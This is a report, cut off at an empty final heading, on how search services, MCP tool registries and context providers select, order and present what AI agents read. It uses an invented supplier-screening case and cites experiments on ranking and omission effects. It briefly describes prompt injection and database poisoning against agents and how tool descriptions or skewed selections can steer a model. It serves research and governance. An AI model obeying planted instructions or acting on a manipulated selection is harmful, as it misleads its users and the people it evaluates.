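# Governing the Services That Decide What AI Agents Read, Remember and Use

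## What stands between an AI agent and the information it acts on

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools and acting on what they return. A tool is any outside function the model can call, such as a web search, a database lookup or a payment. Other companies run many of the services that supply an agent with tools and information. Some search the web for it, some keep directories of tools, and some add documents or memories to its input before it starts work. These services are intermediaries, meaning that they select, order or present the information or tools an agent gets. Governing them means deciding who may check those choices and who is accountable for them.

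### The agent loop and the context

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, describes this loop. The model receives the user's request, along with standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the conversation so far. It replies with text, a request to call a tool, or both. The surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which replies again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. In the documentation's example, the agent fixes failing software tests in four turns. It runs the tests in the first, reads two files in the second, edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth.

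The context is all the text a model processes when it answers or acts. It grows with every turn because tool results stay in it. Its length is limited, and Anthropic's engineers report that models recall information less accurately as the context gets longer. When the context nears its limit, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. So at every step some person or program has to choose what the model reads.

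A model also draws on what it learned in training. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, describes when Claude relies on that knowledge and when it searches. Claude answers directly on established facts, mathematics and basic science, and searches for recent events, current prices, and facts about organisations, people or products that may have changed. Much of what people want agents to act on is in the second group. An intermediary therefore has a good deal of influence over whether an agent believes a supplier is solvent, but little over what it believes about the boiling point of water.

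In this report, saying that an agent knows or believes something means only that it treats the thing as true when it acts, and implies nothing about minds. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) similarly sets aside whether AI systems can form justified beliefs and focuses on what the systems do.

### How a tool reaches the agent

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others adopted it within months, and *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it became the de facto standard within a year of its release. In December 2025 the protocol moved to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, an open-source body. By July 2026 the protocol's main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to Model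 Context Protocol (2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out three roles. The host is the application in which the agent runs. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or across the internet. A client is the connector inside the host, one for each server. A tool call then goes like this:

1. The host connects a client to the server. Until July 2026 the two opened with a handshake. Now each request stands alone, and the client may ask beforehand what the server can do but need not.
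2. The client asks for the list of tools. For each tool the server sends a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects.
3. The model reads those descriptions as part of its context and chooses a tool.
4. The client sends the server the tool's name and the inputs the model has filled in.
5. The server returns a result, the host adds it to the context, and the model carries on from there.

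Whoever runs the server supplies the text that the model uses to choose a tool. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse any tool call. It requires clients to distrust a tool's "annotations", optional labels describing its behavior, unless they come from a trusted server. This requirement does not mention the tool's description, which is a separate field.

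Microsoft pointed out in April 2026 that anyone can host a server and that the protocol has no built-in way to check rules before a call runs. Microsoft was introducing its own product to fill that gap. The specification makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy, which in practice means whoever builds the host.

### Three kinds of intermediary

A retrieval service takes an agent's query and returns a short ranked list of pages or passages. The browser company Brave sells one such service to developers, the Brave Search API, which searches Brave's own index of 40 billion web pages. Microsoft closed the public version of its rival Bing service to developers in August 2025. Brave says in its marketing that it supplies live web results to most of the ten leading language models, and that for some of them it is the only search index. If these marketing claims are even roughly right,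 one company's ranking decisions affect the users of several competing assistants.

A tool registry is a directory where providers list tools for agents, or the people who set agents up, to find and connect. The official MCP Registry opened in preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Each listing gives a server's name, location, startup instructions and description, usually in the provider's own words. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* calls this metadata "deliberately unopinionated". The registry verifies who owns a name but leaves curation and ratings to downstream marketplaces. Agents' host applications are supposed to read those marketplaces rather than the registry. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* documents one of these downstream layers, which can limit the collection to approved servers or add usage figures and security audits. A tool may therefore have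 to pass two selections before any agent can find it.

A context provider automatically adds documents, memories or instructions to an agent's context, whereas a tool runs only when the model calls it. Microsoft's toolkit for building agents includes a component called a context provider. It runs each time the agent receives a request, before the model starts work, and can insert past messages, a user's preferences or passages from a knowledge base into the prompt. Afterwards it can extract facts from the reply and store them for next time. Microsoft warns that important information can drop out silently if the context grows too long.

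Several other parties have a stake in these choices. Publishers write the pages that a retrieval service ranks, and tool providers build the tools that a registry lists. The model developer trains the model, the deployer (a company or a person) puts the agent into use, and the user gives it a task. The people and firms whom the information is about also have a stake. One company can hold several of these positions. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude, runs the search tool Claude uses and keeps a subregistry.

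Website owners and their security contractors also affect what an intermediary can choose from. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that laws and terms of service written before AI agents existed leave platforms "practically unlimited discretion" to turn agents away. A page may therefore be missing from an agent's context because a platform turned the agent away, rather than because a search service didn't select the page.

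### A purchasing agent screens a supplier

The following case is invented, though New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* lists procurement among the workplace uses of agents. A pump manufacturer uses an agent in its purchasing department. A buyer asks the agent whether the company can take on Aldway Castings, a small foundry, for an €80,000 order.

1. Before the model reads the request, a context provider searches the manufacturer's thirty-page purchasing policy and adds three passages. One of them demands a credit check on every new supplier. A fourth passage sends any supplier with a contested court record to a human reviewer, but its wording does not resemble the buyer's request, so the provider leaves it out. It also adds a note from an earlier session: Aldway once delivered late. The designers of the context provider have decided which parts of the company's own policy the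 agent works from.
2. The agent searches for "Aldway Castings late delivery lawsuit", having taken some of those words from the note. The retrieval service holds sixty pages that mention the foundry and returns five. At the top is a trade-press report that a customer sued Aldway over cracked housings. A notice that the court dismissed the claim ranks ninth, and the agent never receives it. The service has decided which pages to return, in what order, and which two lines of each to show as a snippet, the short summary under a result.
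3. For the credit check the agent turns to a tool marketplace. Eleven tools there would do the job, and the marketplace shows two. The agent picks the one whose listing promises complete risk coverage. The marketplace has decided which tools the agent could consider, and the tool's provider has decided how its own product sounds.
4. The tool returns the words "elevated risk" and no reasons. Its provider has decided how much of the underlying file to pass on.

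The agent recommends rejection, and the buyer agrees after reading one paragraph with two links under it. The customer did sue, the delivery was late, and the risk rating followed the provider's formula, so nobody in the chain lied. But the agent did not have the fourth policy passage, which would have given it grounds to refer the case to a human, or the dismissal notice, which would have given it grounds to discount the lawsuit.

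### Inclusion, order, presentation and timing

The people who made those choices could influence an agent through the inclusion, order, presentation and timing of information. Inclusion determines what enters the context, and the policy passage and the court notice were both left out. Order determines what comes first, as with the lawsuit report at the top of the results. Presentation is the form the material takes, such as two lines in place of an article, a provider's sales language, or a rating without its reasons. Timing is when the material arrives.

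Timing is the easiest of these to overlook. The note about late delivery came before the first search and changed what the agent searched for. At the end, the same note would have been one more fact to weigh. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which the output of an early step becomes part of the context for later ones. In a long task, however, early material can have less influence, because a summary may have replaced it by the time the agent decides.

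The selection and order of what an agent reads need not influence it equally. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tested the two separately in a controlled experiment. Agents read fifty short posts about remote work, all drawn from one balanced pool, and then chose a company's policy on where staff should work. Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, chose a remote-first policy every time when the posts were balanced or favoured remote work. When forty posts leaned towards the office and ten were neutral, it chose a hybrid policy in 34 of 50 runs. Reordering the same fifty posts made no significant difference. A second model, Gemma 4-e4b, chose the hybrid policy in all 300 of its trials, whatever it read.

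Usman also tested three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.6 models, and none shifted significantly on any single question after reading 45 one-sided documents. So selection alone can shift some agents on the one synthetic subject Usman used, but how far depends heavily on the model and the program around it.

### How an intermediary differs from an attacker

Most research on agent security concerns attacks by outsiders. An outsider can plant instructions in a web page, hoping an agent will obey them, which is called prompt injection, or insert false records into a database the agent consults. Either way, the attacker has to get material into a source the agent uses, and a filter might catch that material.

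An intermediary already has access to the agent because the deployer chose it or accepted it as a default, and its output arrives through the channel the agent uses for legitimate information. It handles every request, whereas a page planted by an attacker matters only when a query retrieves it. It can also mislead the agent without false statements or hidden instructions. Usman's one-sided contexts consisted of ordinary posts, so a filter would have had no malicious text to remove. Developers cannot solve the problem by training agents to respond less to evidence, because agents must respond to evidence to do their job. According to Usman, the problem begins when the agent or its developer treats a skewed selection as representative.

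Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EpiSEM-Bench*, tested how omission alone affects an agent that is about to act. They built 300 pairs of tasks in areas such as finance and travel booking. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and tools, but one fact about the world differs. For example, a payment falls within the authorisation limit in one version and exceeds it in the other. They then deleted selected facts from the tools' responses and left everything else true and unchanged.

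The ten tested models, including GPT-6-Luna and Claude-Haiku-5.5, varied widely in how often they took a prohibited action. All ten did so less often when they could query a separate audit tool that returned the missing facts, although some often failed to query it, or queried it and still acted wrongly. Not every failure came from the omissions, since Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-31B-IT frequently broke the rules even when they had all the facts.

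These deletions were deliberate, unlike most omissions by an intermediary. When a service returns only five pages out of sixty, that selection is usually what the deployer is paying for. The agent can't tell a biased omission from an ordinary one.

### Who can see the selection

Suppose the manufacturer's head of purchasing later wants to know why the agent turned Aldway down. If the agent used Anthropic's search tool, the response lists the address, title and age of each page it found. The text that the model read comes back encrypted, including for customers who use the tool through Google Cloud, according to that platform's documentation. Citations quote at most 150 characters. The head of purchasing can open the addresses, but the pages may have changed, and nothing shows which passages the model read. In newer versions of the tool, Claude also writes code to filter the results before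 they enter its context.

The deployer has some coarse controls. It can restrict searches to certain websites, block others and cap the number of searches. It can also log the results from tools connected through MCP, because those results pass through the host. But it can't use these controls to recover the candidate set, which is everything an intermediary could have returned, including what it left out. The manufacturer therefore could not log the dismissal notice in ninth place.

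According to New America's brief, most users will never hear of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a single prompt can set off actions across dozens of services without the user authorising or seeing them. Users often can't see what an agent remembers about earlier sessions either.

Aldway is not a customer of the retrieval service, the marketplace or the context provider, and none of them tells it that it was screened. It is unsettled who would be liable to Aldway for a wrongful rejection, and Aldway has no established way to ask that the dismissal be shown wherever the lawsuit is.

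## How search and retrieval services choose what an agent reads

A page has to pass through several rounds of selection before an agent uses it. The agent first turns the user's request into a query. The retrieval service matches that query against its index, the store of pages it has collected, then ranks the matches, keeps a few and attaches a snippet to each. The agent opens some of those results and uses fewer. In the foundry case, the notice that the court had dismissed the claim against Aldway ranked ninth, so the service didn't keep it, but it could have been lost at any of the other steps.

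### Writing the query

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied these steps in everyday use. The researchers, led from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, asked users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek to request their chat histories under European data-protection law and donate them. The 613 donors supplied 171,264 conversations, about 84% of them from ChatGPT. Because users of different assistants ask different things, the researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company through the company's developer interface.

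The models differed in how often they searched. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of the 1,000 prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Developers' instructions explain part of the difference. When the researchers gave GPT-5.3-chat's search instructions to o4-mini, another OpenAI model, o4-mini searched for 478 prompts instead of 634, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's count. Searching didn't always make answers more accurate. A grading model scored the factual accuracy of answers out of five, and search raised GPT-5.3-chat's average from 2.81 to 3.50 but slightly lowered Claude's, from 3.41 to 3.29.

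When an agent does search, it shortens the request. Nearly 80% of the donated prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 15. The researchers traced 80% of the terms in first-round queries to the conversation history. The purchasing agent similarly took "late delivery" from an old note. Later queries increasingly used terms from earlier results, so a retrieval service can influence what the agent searches for next as well as what it reads now.

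The agent can also make part of the choice itself by naming a website in the query. Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT's retrieval stack* reports that in mid-August 2026, ChatGPT did this in 58.1% of queries in the paid reasoning mode at high effort and 3.5% of queries in the fast free mode. In the reasoning mode, then, the model has often picked the publisher before the service ranks anything.

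### What the index holds

A search service can't give an agent a page that isn't in its index. In July 2025, Abhishek Iyer put an invented word on an unlinked page and submitted the page only to Google. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reported that ChatGPT found the page almost immediately after Google indexed it. This suggests that ChatGPT was using Google's results at the time.

The operator decides which sites its crawler (the program that collects pages) visits, how often it returns, and how far it respects site owners' wishes. Many owners publish a file called robots.txt that lists addresses crawlers should leave alone. On 17 October 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek opened its search engine to outside developers, along with a tool that fetches single pages. Mohanadasan tested both that day and found that the fetching tool returned pages that robots.txt disallowed (*I tested DeepSeek’s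 new search API*, 2026). The tool's requests looked like those of an ordinary Firefox browser and did not identify DeepSeek, so a site owner would have had trouble recognising and blocking them.

Publishers can also send material straight to an operator. For *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), the digital-marketing consultancy RESONEO captured 1,249 ChatGPT answers in July 2026 and analysed the data behind them. Reuters appeared 120 times in ChatGPT's results, but ten dedicated attempts to retrieve Reuters articles through OpenAI's developer interface found none. RESONEO takes this as evidence of a direct feed. Its account of how ChatGPT works is partly inference because OpenAI does not document most of what it describes. RESONEO also sells advice on appearing in AI answers.

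An index also holds copies of pages made at an earlier date. Of 308 Wikipedia results that RESONEO examined, 209 came from copies between eight and ninety days old. Copies of Reddit threads typically dated from the day the thread began, so they lacked corrections posted in later replies. In Aldway's case, an index could hold a copy of the page about the lawsuit that predates the dismissal.

### Matching and ranking

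Services match queries to pages in two main ways. One is keyword matching, in which the service keeps a list of the pages that contain each word. A page scores higher if it uses the query's words often, and rare words count for more than common ones. This works well for names such as "Aldway Castings", but badly when the page and the query use different words, such as a notice headed "claim dismissed" and a query that says "lawsuit".

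Embedding-based matching handles such differences in wording. A model converts the query and each page or passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and has learned to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The service then compares them, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the document's. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Firecrawl's *What ranking algorithms are used for web search APIs?* describes modern services as combining vector matching with older signals, including links to a page, its freshness and users' behavior.

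The operator sets the weight of each signal. Google and Bing keep their formulas as trade secrets to make them harder to game, as the US government's search service, Search.gov, notes in *Relevance Ranking*. DeepSeek reveals slightly more. It gives each result an authority tier from 0 to 4, where 3 and above counts as highly authoritative, and a "rerank score" from 0 to 3, which combines relevance, authority, freshness and other signals.

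In 1,000 results on search marketing, Mohanadasan found that the median rerank score rose from 0.95 for pages in authority tier 1 to 1.98 for those in tier 4. Authoritative pages may also have been more relevant, so these medians don't isolate the effect of authority on the score. DeepSeek's documentation describes authority as a property of the page, but on each of the twelve hosts he probed, every page had the same tier. Spam documents on government and university hosts were in tier 4, the highest, while his own site was in tier 1. If the tier is set by host, a spammer who gets a file onto a university's server gets the university's tier for that file in every search an agent runs through the service.

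The donated conversations show that search results differ widely between assistants. Amani and colleagues found that ten domains supplied 21.3% of the results ChatGPT received and 32.3% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube dominated both lists and ranked high for DeepSeek, but were absent from Claude's results. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent in DeepSeek's results and absent from the other three. The donors had asked different questions, which could explain some of this, but strong differences remained when the models received the same 1,000 prompts. The researchers could not see the ranking systems, so they can't say whether Reddit was absent from Claude's results because of a filter, a missing licence or Reddit blocking a crawler.

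### The cut and the snippet

After ranking, the service discards most of what it found. The averages below come from the conversations donated to Amani and colleagues. The last column gives the share of results that the assistant cited.

| Assistant | Queries per prompt | Results per query | Results per prompt | Results cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.07 | 14.06 | 43.24 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.80 | 9.19 | 16.61 | 19.9% |
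| Grok | 4.55 | 8.95 | 40.68 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.63 | 5.46 | 14.37 | 34.1% |

The developer who connects a service may be able to change how many results it returns. According to DeepSeek's guide to its service, *Search & Fetch*, developers can request between 1 and 50 results, with 10 as the default. They can also restrict a search by website, language or publication date, and request each page's content as well as its summary. Ranked ninth, Aldway's dismissal notice would have been included under DeepSeek's default, but not under the five-result limit in the foundry case.

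For many answers, the model reads only a snippet of each page. Search Engine Land reports that in ChatGPT's fast mode, the model opened no pages in 93% of answers and worked from titles and snippets of about 200 characters. OpenAI's index takes each snippet from the top of the page when its crawler visits, so the snippet is the same whatever the user asks. One snippet contained only a table of contents. If a two-page court notice gave its ruling in the last line, a model that read only the snippet would miss the ruling.

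Licences can also affect presentation. OpenAI limits how many words the model may paraphrase from each source. RESONEO found a limit of 200 words for most of the web and 100 words for eleven domains, all known to have licensed their content to OpenAI. Another group, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, had a limit of 25 words. RESONEO could not explain that limit, because some publishers in the group had agreements with OpenAI and others did not.

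### From opening a page to using it

ChatGPT opened only about one in eighty of the pages it retrieved, and almost always in the paid reasoning mode. It cited 74% of the pages it opened and 7% of those it retrieved but did not open. The model presumably opens the pages that already look most useful, so opening a page may not be what led to the citation. RESONEO found that the opened pages were often regulatory, official or primary sources.

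Citations are an incomplete record of what an assistant used. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and had a model check which pages supported each one. Human checkers agreed with the model's judgments 93% of the time. Citations placed directly after a claim supported it in 30 to 46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53% of claims had support only in pages the assistant retrieved but never cited. For a further 15 to 20% or more, the researchers found no support in any retrieved page.

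A page can support a claim that the model had already learned in training, so the 14 to 53% is an inexact measure of how much the assistants took from uncited pages. But it does show that the links under an answer are a poor guide to what the model read. The buyer could not have told from the two links under the recommendation on Aldway which other pages had counted against the foundry.

### The reach of a page

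The chance that a given page influences an agent is the product of the chances at each step:

reach = P(indexed) × P(returned | indexed) × P(opened | returned) × P(used | opened)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the chance that the service returns the page if its index holds it. Because the terms are multiplied, the product is zero if any term is zero. The numbers below are invented for the two pages about Aldway's lawsuit.

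| Step | Lawsuit report | Dismissal notice | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed | 0.95 | 0.70 | The service, within what the site owner allows |
| Returned | 0.60 | 0.10 | The service, given the agent's query and the developer's settings |
| Opened | 0.50 | 0.50 | The agent, judging largely by the service's snippet |
| Used | 0.80 | 0.80 | The agent |
| **Reach** | **0.228** | **0.028** | |

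The report is about eight times as likely as the notice to influence the agent. The whole difference arises in the first two steps, because the agent treats the two identically once it has them. If the court rewrote its notice so well that the agent always used it after opening it, the notice's reach would rise only from 0.028 to 0.035. It would rise to 0.168 if the service returned the notice as often as the report.

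An agent can recover some of this loss by searching more than once. If each of three independent queries has a 0.1 chance of returning the notice, the chance that at least one returns it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. But similar queries to one service tend to return the same pages, so the real gain would usually be smaller.

The formula also leaves out a common route, because it assumes that the agent must open a page to use it. Among the pages for which RESONEO could compare the two routes, ChatGPT cited 326 that it had opened and 4,303 that it had not. A fuller version replaces the last two terms with the sum of both routes:

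P(opened) × P(used | opened) + P(not opened) × P(used | not opened)

These probabilities all apply to pages the service has already returned. The second route gives the service more control than the original formula suggests, because the snippet is then all the agent gets from the page. In fast mode, ChatGPT uses search results this way nearly all the time.

### How far the results differ from ordinary search

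An outsider who tries to check an AI assistant's selections by running the same search on Google or Bing will miss many of the sites it used. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of 55,936 queries on Google, Bing and six AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the domains returned, 37% appeared only in the AI products' answers and 38% appeared in both kinds of search. The AI products cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 pages in an ordinary set of results.

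The researchers compared the pages that the AI products cited, which are a fraction of those they retrieved, with the first page of Google's and Bing's results. Some of the 37% may therefore have been on Google's second page. When the two kinds of search shared a domain, it was most often the one that Google or Bing ranked first. Ordinary search is a partial check at best, because a supplier that looks itself up on Google may see quite different pages from the ones a customer's agent relied on.

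### Who supplies the search

Indexing the whole web is expensive, and few companies do it. Brave is one, and since October 2026 DeepSeek has also sold access to its own index, at $0.75 per thousand calls. DeepSeek says its index has hundreds of billions of pages, several times the size Brave reports for its own. Microsoft has closed its public Bing service but still supplies search to AI companies. *ChatGPT built its own search index*, a September 2026 study by the software vendor Peec, lists a Microsoft product called Web IQ among ChatGPT's sources.

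Resellers collect another company's search results and sell them on. OpenAI and Perplexity both used Google results scraped by SerpApi, according to a news report summarised in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025). In 2026, RESONEO found signs of the same practice in results carrying a supplier label that it links to Bright Data, another scraping firm. One in three of the addresses under that label appeared on Google's first page for the same query, compared with one in twenty on Bing's. When an address appeared on Google, its title matched Google's character for character nine times in ten.

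More specialized services include Exa and Tavily, which sell search made for AI developers, and Yelp and TripAdvisor, which are among those supplying ChatGPT with information on local businesses. Peec counts at least eight outside providers in all.

AI laboratories are also building their own indexes. OpenAI's, labelled "labrador" internally, appears to be separate from Bing's, since only 1.5% of its addresses were among Bing's top twenty results for the same queries. In testimony reported by Peec, an OpenAI witness said the company had aimed to answer 80% of queries from its own index. He said that even with full access to Google's data, OpenAI would need at least five years to find out whether it could answer all of them.

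The mix of sources behind ChatGPT's search results depends on the question and on what the user pays. Green's *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources?* found that stable factual questions overwhelmingly went to OpenAI's own index, while questions about recent events went to outside suppliers more often. Search Engine Land reports that in August 2026, free users who switched on ChatGPT's reasoning mode got 74.7% of their results from OpenAI's index, while paying users in the comparable mode got 75.3% of theirs from scraped Google results. Two employees of the pump manufacturer could therefore ask ChatGPT the same question about Aldway and get answers based on largely different collections of pages.

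Neither employee could easily find this out. Until 21 July 2026, the data ChatGPT sent to the browser included the name of each result's supplier. OpenAI then removed that label, and outsiders now have to infer the supplier from details such as the length of titles and snippets. When RESONEO repeated prompts on the same account two days later, a third of them returned results from a different supplier.

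### One index's error and many agents

Different assistants can depend on the same search index. Brave says it supplies most of the leading models, and at least two of Google's competitors have received resold Google results. Developers can call DeepSeek's search service through tools including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek launches web search and page-fetching APIs for AI agents* (2026). DeepSeek's authority tiers can therefore affect agents that run in its rivals' software.

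Suppose five manufacturers screen Aldway with five different agents, and any one index has a 0.1 chance of lacking the dismissal notice. The chance that all five agents miss the notice is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, if they use separate indexes with independent gaps, and one in ten if they share one index. The expected number of agents that miss the notice is 0.5 in both cases, but with a shared index either all five miss it or none do. Aldway could then lose all five customers at once, and a buyer who asked a second assistant to check the first would get the same mistake.

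ChatGPT keeps full copies of pages it has opened and can give them to other users. RESONEO, a consultancy, tested this with a page that showed each visitor a different code. When ChatGPT read the page for one account, the server recorded a visit. Twenty-two minutes later, an unconnected account in another country requested the same page through ChatGPT and received the first account's code, but the server recorded no second visit. Once a copy is more than about half an hour old, ChatGPT still gives it to the next user but fetches a new one in the background. Some copies were still in use after more than ninety days. If a copy is wrong or out of date, everyone who asks for that page can receive the error until ChatGPT replaces it.

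Separate companies can also make the same mistake. Zhang, Ye and colleagues looked at queries for which several search products returned domains that security firms had flagged as malicious. For each pair of products, they divided the number of malicious domains that both returned by the number that either returned. This overlap averaged more than one half for 85% of pairs. Shared indexes could produce this pattern, but so could separate indexes with similar ranking methods, because a page built to exploit one method may also exploit the others. Buying from several suppliers would then give less protection than the calculation for five separate indexes suggests.

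The differences that Amani and colleagues found between assistants suggest that they don't all draw on one index already. The danger is greatest when agents share a supplier without their deployers knowing. A company that wants a second opinion from a separate source would need to know which index each assistant used, and ChatGPT no longer discloses this.

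## How the order and apparent agreement of results change an agent's answer

A page that reaches an agent's context doesn't always change the answer, because the model also draws on what it learned in training. Researchers use paired tests to measure how a page or its position affects the answer. They run the same request twice with one thing changed, so they can attribute any consistent difference in the outcome to that change.

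### Supplied text against training

The simplest experiments put a false statement before a question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) did this with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. After reading one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 98% of the time. The models also got many of the questions wrong without the false sentence, so it often didn't replace a correct answer. But Claude and GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence on almost 99% of questions about the best-known third of the subjects.

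The models accepted the false sentence less often when they had already given their own answer before receiving it as a new source. Claude and GPT-5.5 then switched to it about 85% of the time, and just over 70% of the time for the best-known subjects. Instructions had a larger effect. When the prompt included an instruction to use their own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors, Claude followed the false sentence 8% of the time and GPT-5.5 6%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it 71% of the time.

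Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge may protect it less well against a plausible passage than against a bare sentence. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first recorded GPT-5.2's answers without any passage, then gave it a passage and told it to rely on its own knowledge. The model kept its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage made a plausible case for a different answer.

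How much a model relies on supplied text is hard to state as a single number. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Larger models tended to keep more often to the answer they had learned. All 31 relied more on the supplied text when it was a fluent passage than when it was one sentence, and rewording the question could shift the result by tens of percentage points.

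The purchasing agent has probably learned nothing about Aldway Castings, so it has little to check the pages it receives against. Its answer then depends on how it weighs those pages relative to each other.

### Swapping two results

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether the order of search results affects how an agent weighs them. They wrote a program that generates small fictional worlds, each with a question, a known answer and about twenty short documents. In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents correctly name Ines Ashdown, two name Maren Morrow, and the rest are irrelevant. Because the people and events are invented, a model can't answer from its training.

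The agent had one tool for searching and another for opening a document. Its first search always returned the same three results: one document for the right name, one for the wrong name and one irrelevant document. Each came with a title and a snippet of about nine words. The agent could make three tool calls in all, enough for one search and two openings. Xiao and Yu ran each world twice, swapping only the positions of the right and wrong documents. They measured the effect of the swap as

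Δ = (1/n) × Σ [W(wrong document first) − W(right document first)]

where W is 1 if the agent gave the wrong name and 0 if it did not, and the sum runs over the n worlds. Claude Opus 5, for example, gave the wrong name in 61 of 200 worlds when the wrong document came first and in 9 when the right one did. Its effect is (61 − 9)/200, or 26 percentage points.

Putting the wrong document first increased wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by 7.6 to 66 points. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Xiao and Yu detected an order effect in only one model, Qwen3-Next (7.5 points), when they gave the models all five relevant documents in full at the start, with no searching to do.

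The two conditions differ in the evidence the model sees as well as in whether it searches. A model that received everything could see three documents for the right name and two for the wrong one. An agent that searched once and opened both relevant results had one document for each name, written in nearly the same style, and little reason to prefer either. Declining to choose is sensible in that situation, and GLM-5 did so in 89% of its trials, which helps explain why its order effect was the smallest. The experiment shows that when the evidence an agent has read is evenly balanced, the order of the results often determines its answer.

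### Errors with and without opening the right document

Xiao and Yu also recorded which documents each agent opened. The last two columns of the table below cover only trials in which the wrong document came first, with the number of trials in brackets.

| Model | Order effect (points) | Declined to choose | Wrong after opening the right document | Wrong without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
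| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 89% | 4% (192) | 100% (8) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% | 34% (165) | 51% (35) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 67% | 16% (190) | 100% (10) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% | 12% (175) | 100% (24) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% | 0% (58) | 43% (142) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% | 41% (198) | 100% (2) |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 53% | 22% (159) | 100% (41) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% | 69% (193) | 29% (7) |
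| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21% | 66% (181) | 100% (19) |

Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong name after opening the right document, but it did not open that document in 142 of 200 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M2.5 nearly always opened it and still gave the wrong name about two-thirds of the time. A longer search budget or an instruction to open more results might help Opus 5, but would help the other two less because they had already read the document that should have changed their answer.

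These columns don't prove what caused the results, because each agent chose what to open. An agent that left the right document unopened may also have seen part of it in the snippet. The grading sometimes mistakenly counted an answer as wrong because it mentioned the wrong name without choosing it. Correcting the cases that Xiao and Yu found lowers Opus 5's order effect from 26 to 23 points.

### Starting from a wrong guess

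An agent's search can also go wrong because of what is already in its context. In a second experiment by Xiao and Yu, the user added a guess to the question and asked the agent to check it. A wrong guess lowered accuracy by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the drop happened at the search stage. The share of Luna's queries containing the guessed name rose from 14% to 79%, and the share of trials that turned up any document for the right answer fell from 76% to about 20%. The search tool matched keywords, so queries containing the wrong name returned pages about that name.

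Other models found and opened the opposing documents about as often as before but gave wrong answers more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 15 points of accuracy this way and GLM-5 lost 21. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 had no detectable loss.

A third experiment gave the agent a history of ten fruitless research steps before it started. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search every time when it had no history, 87% of the time after ten irrelevant steps, and 23.5% of the time after ten steps towards a dead end. Seven other models switched less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant steps, by 4 to 17 percentage points. The old note about Aldway's late delivery, which supplied words for the query, could also commit the agent to one line of inquiry.

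Deployers can reduce the effect of a wrong guess with an instruction, but the same instruction can make another model less accurate. When Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, accuracy rose by 40 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 for GLM-5. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing documents more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

### Forged authority and invented agreement

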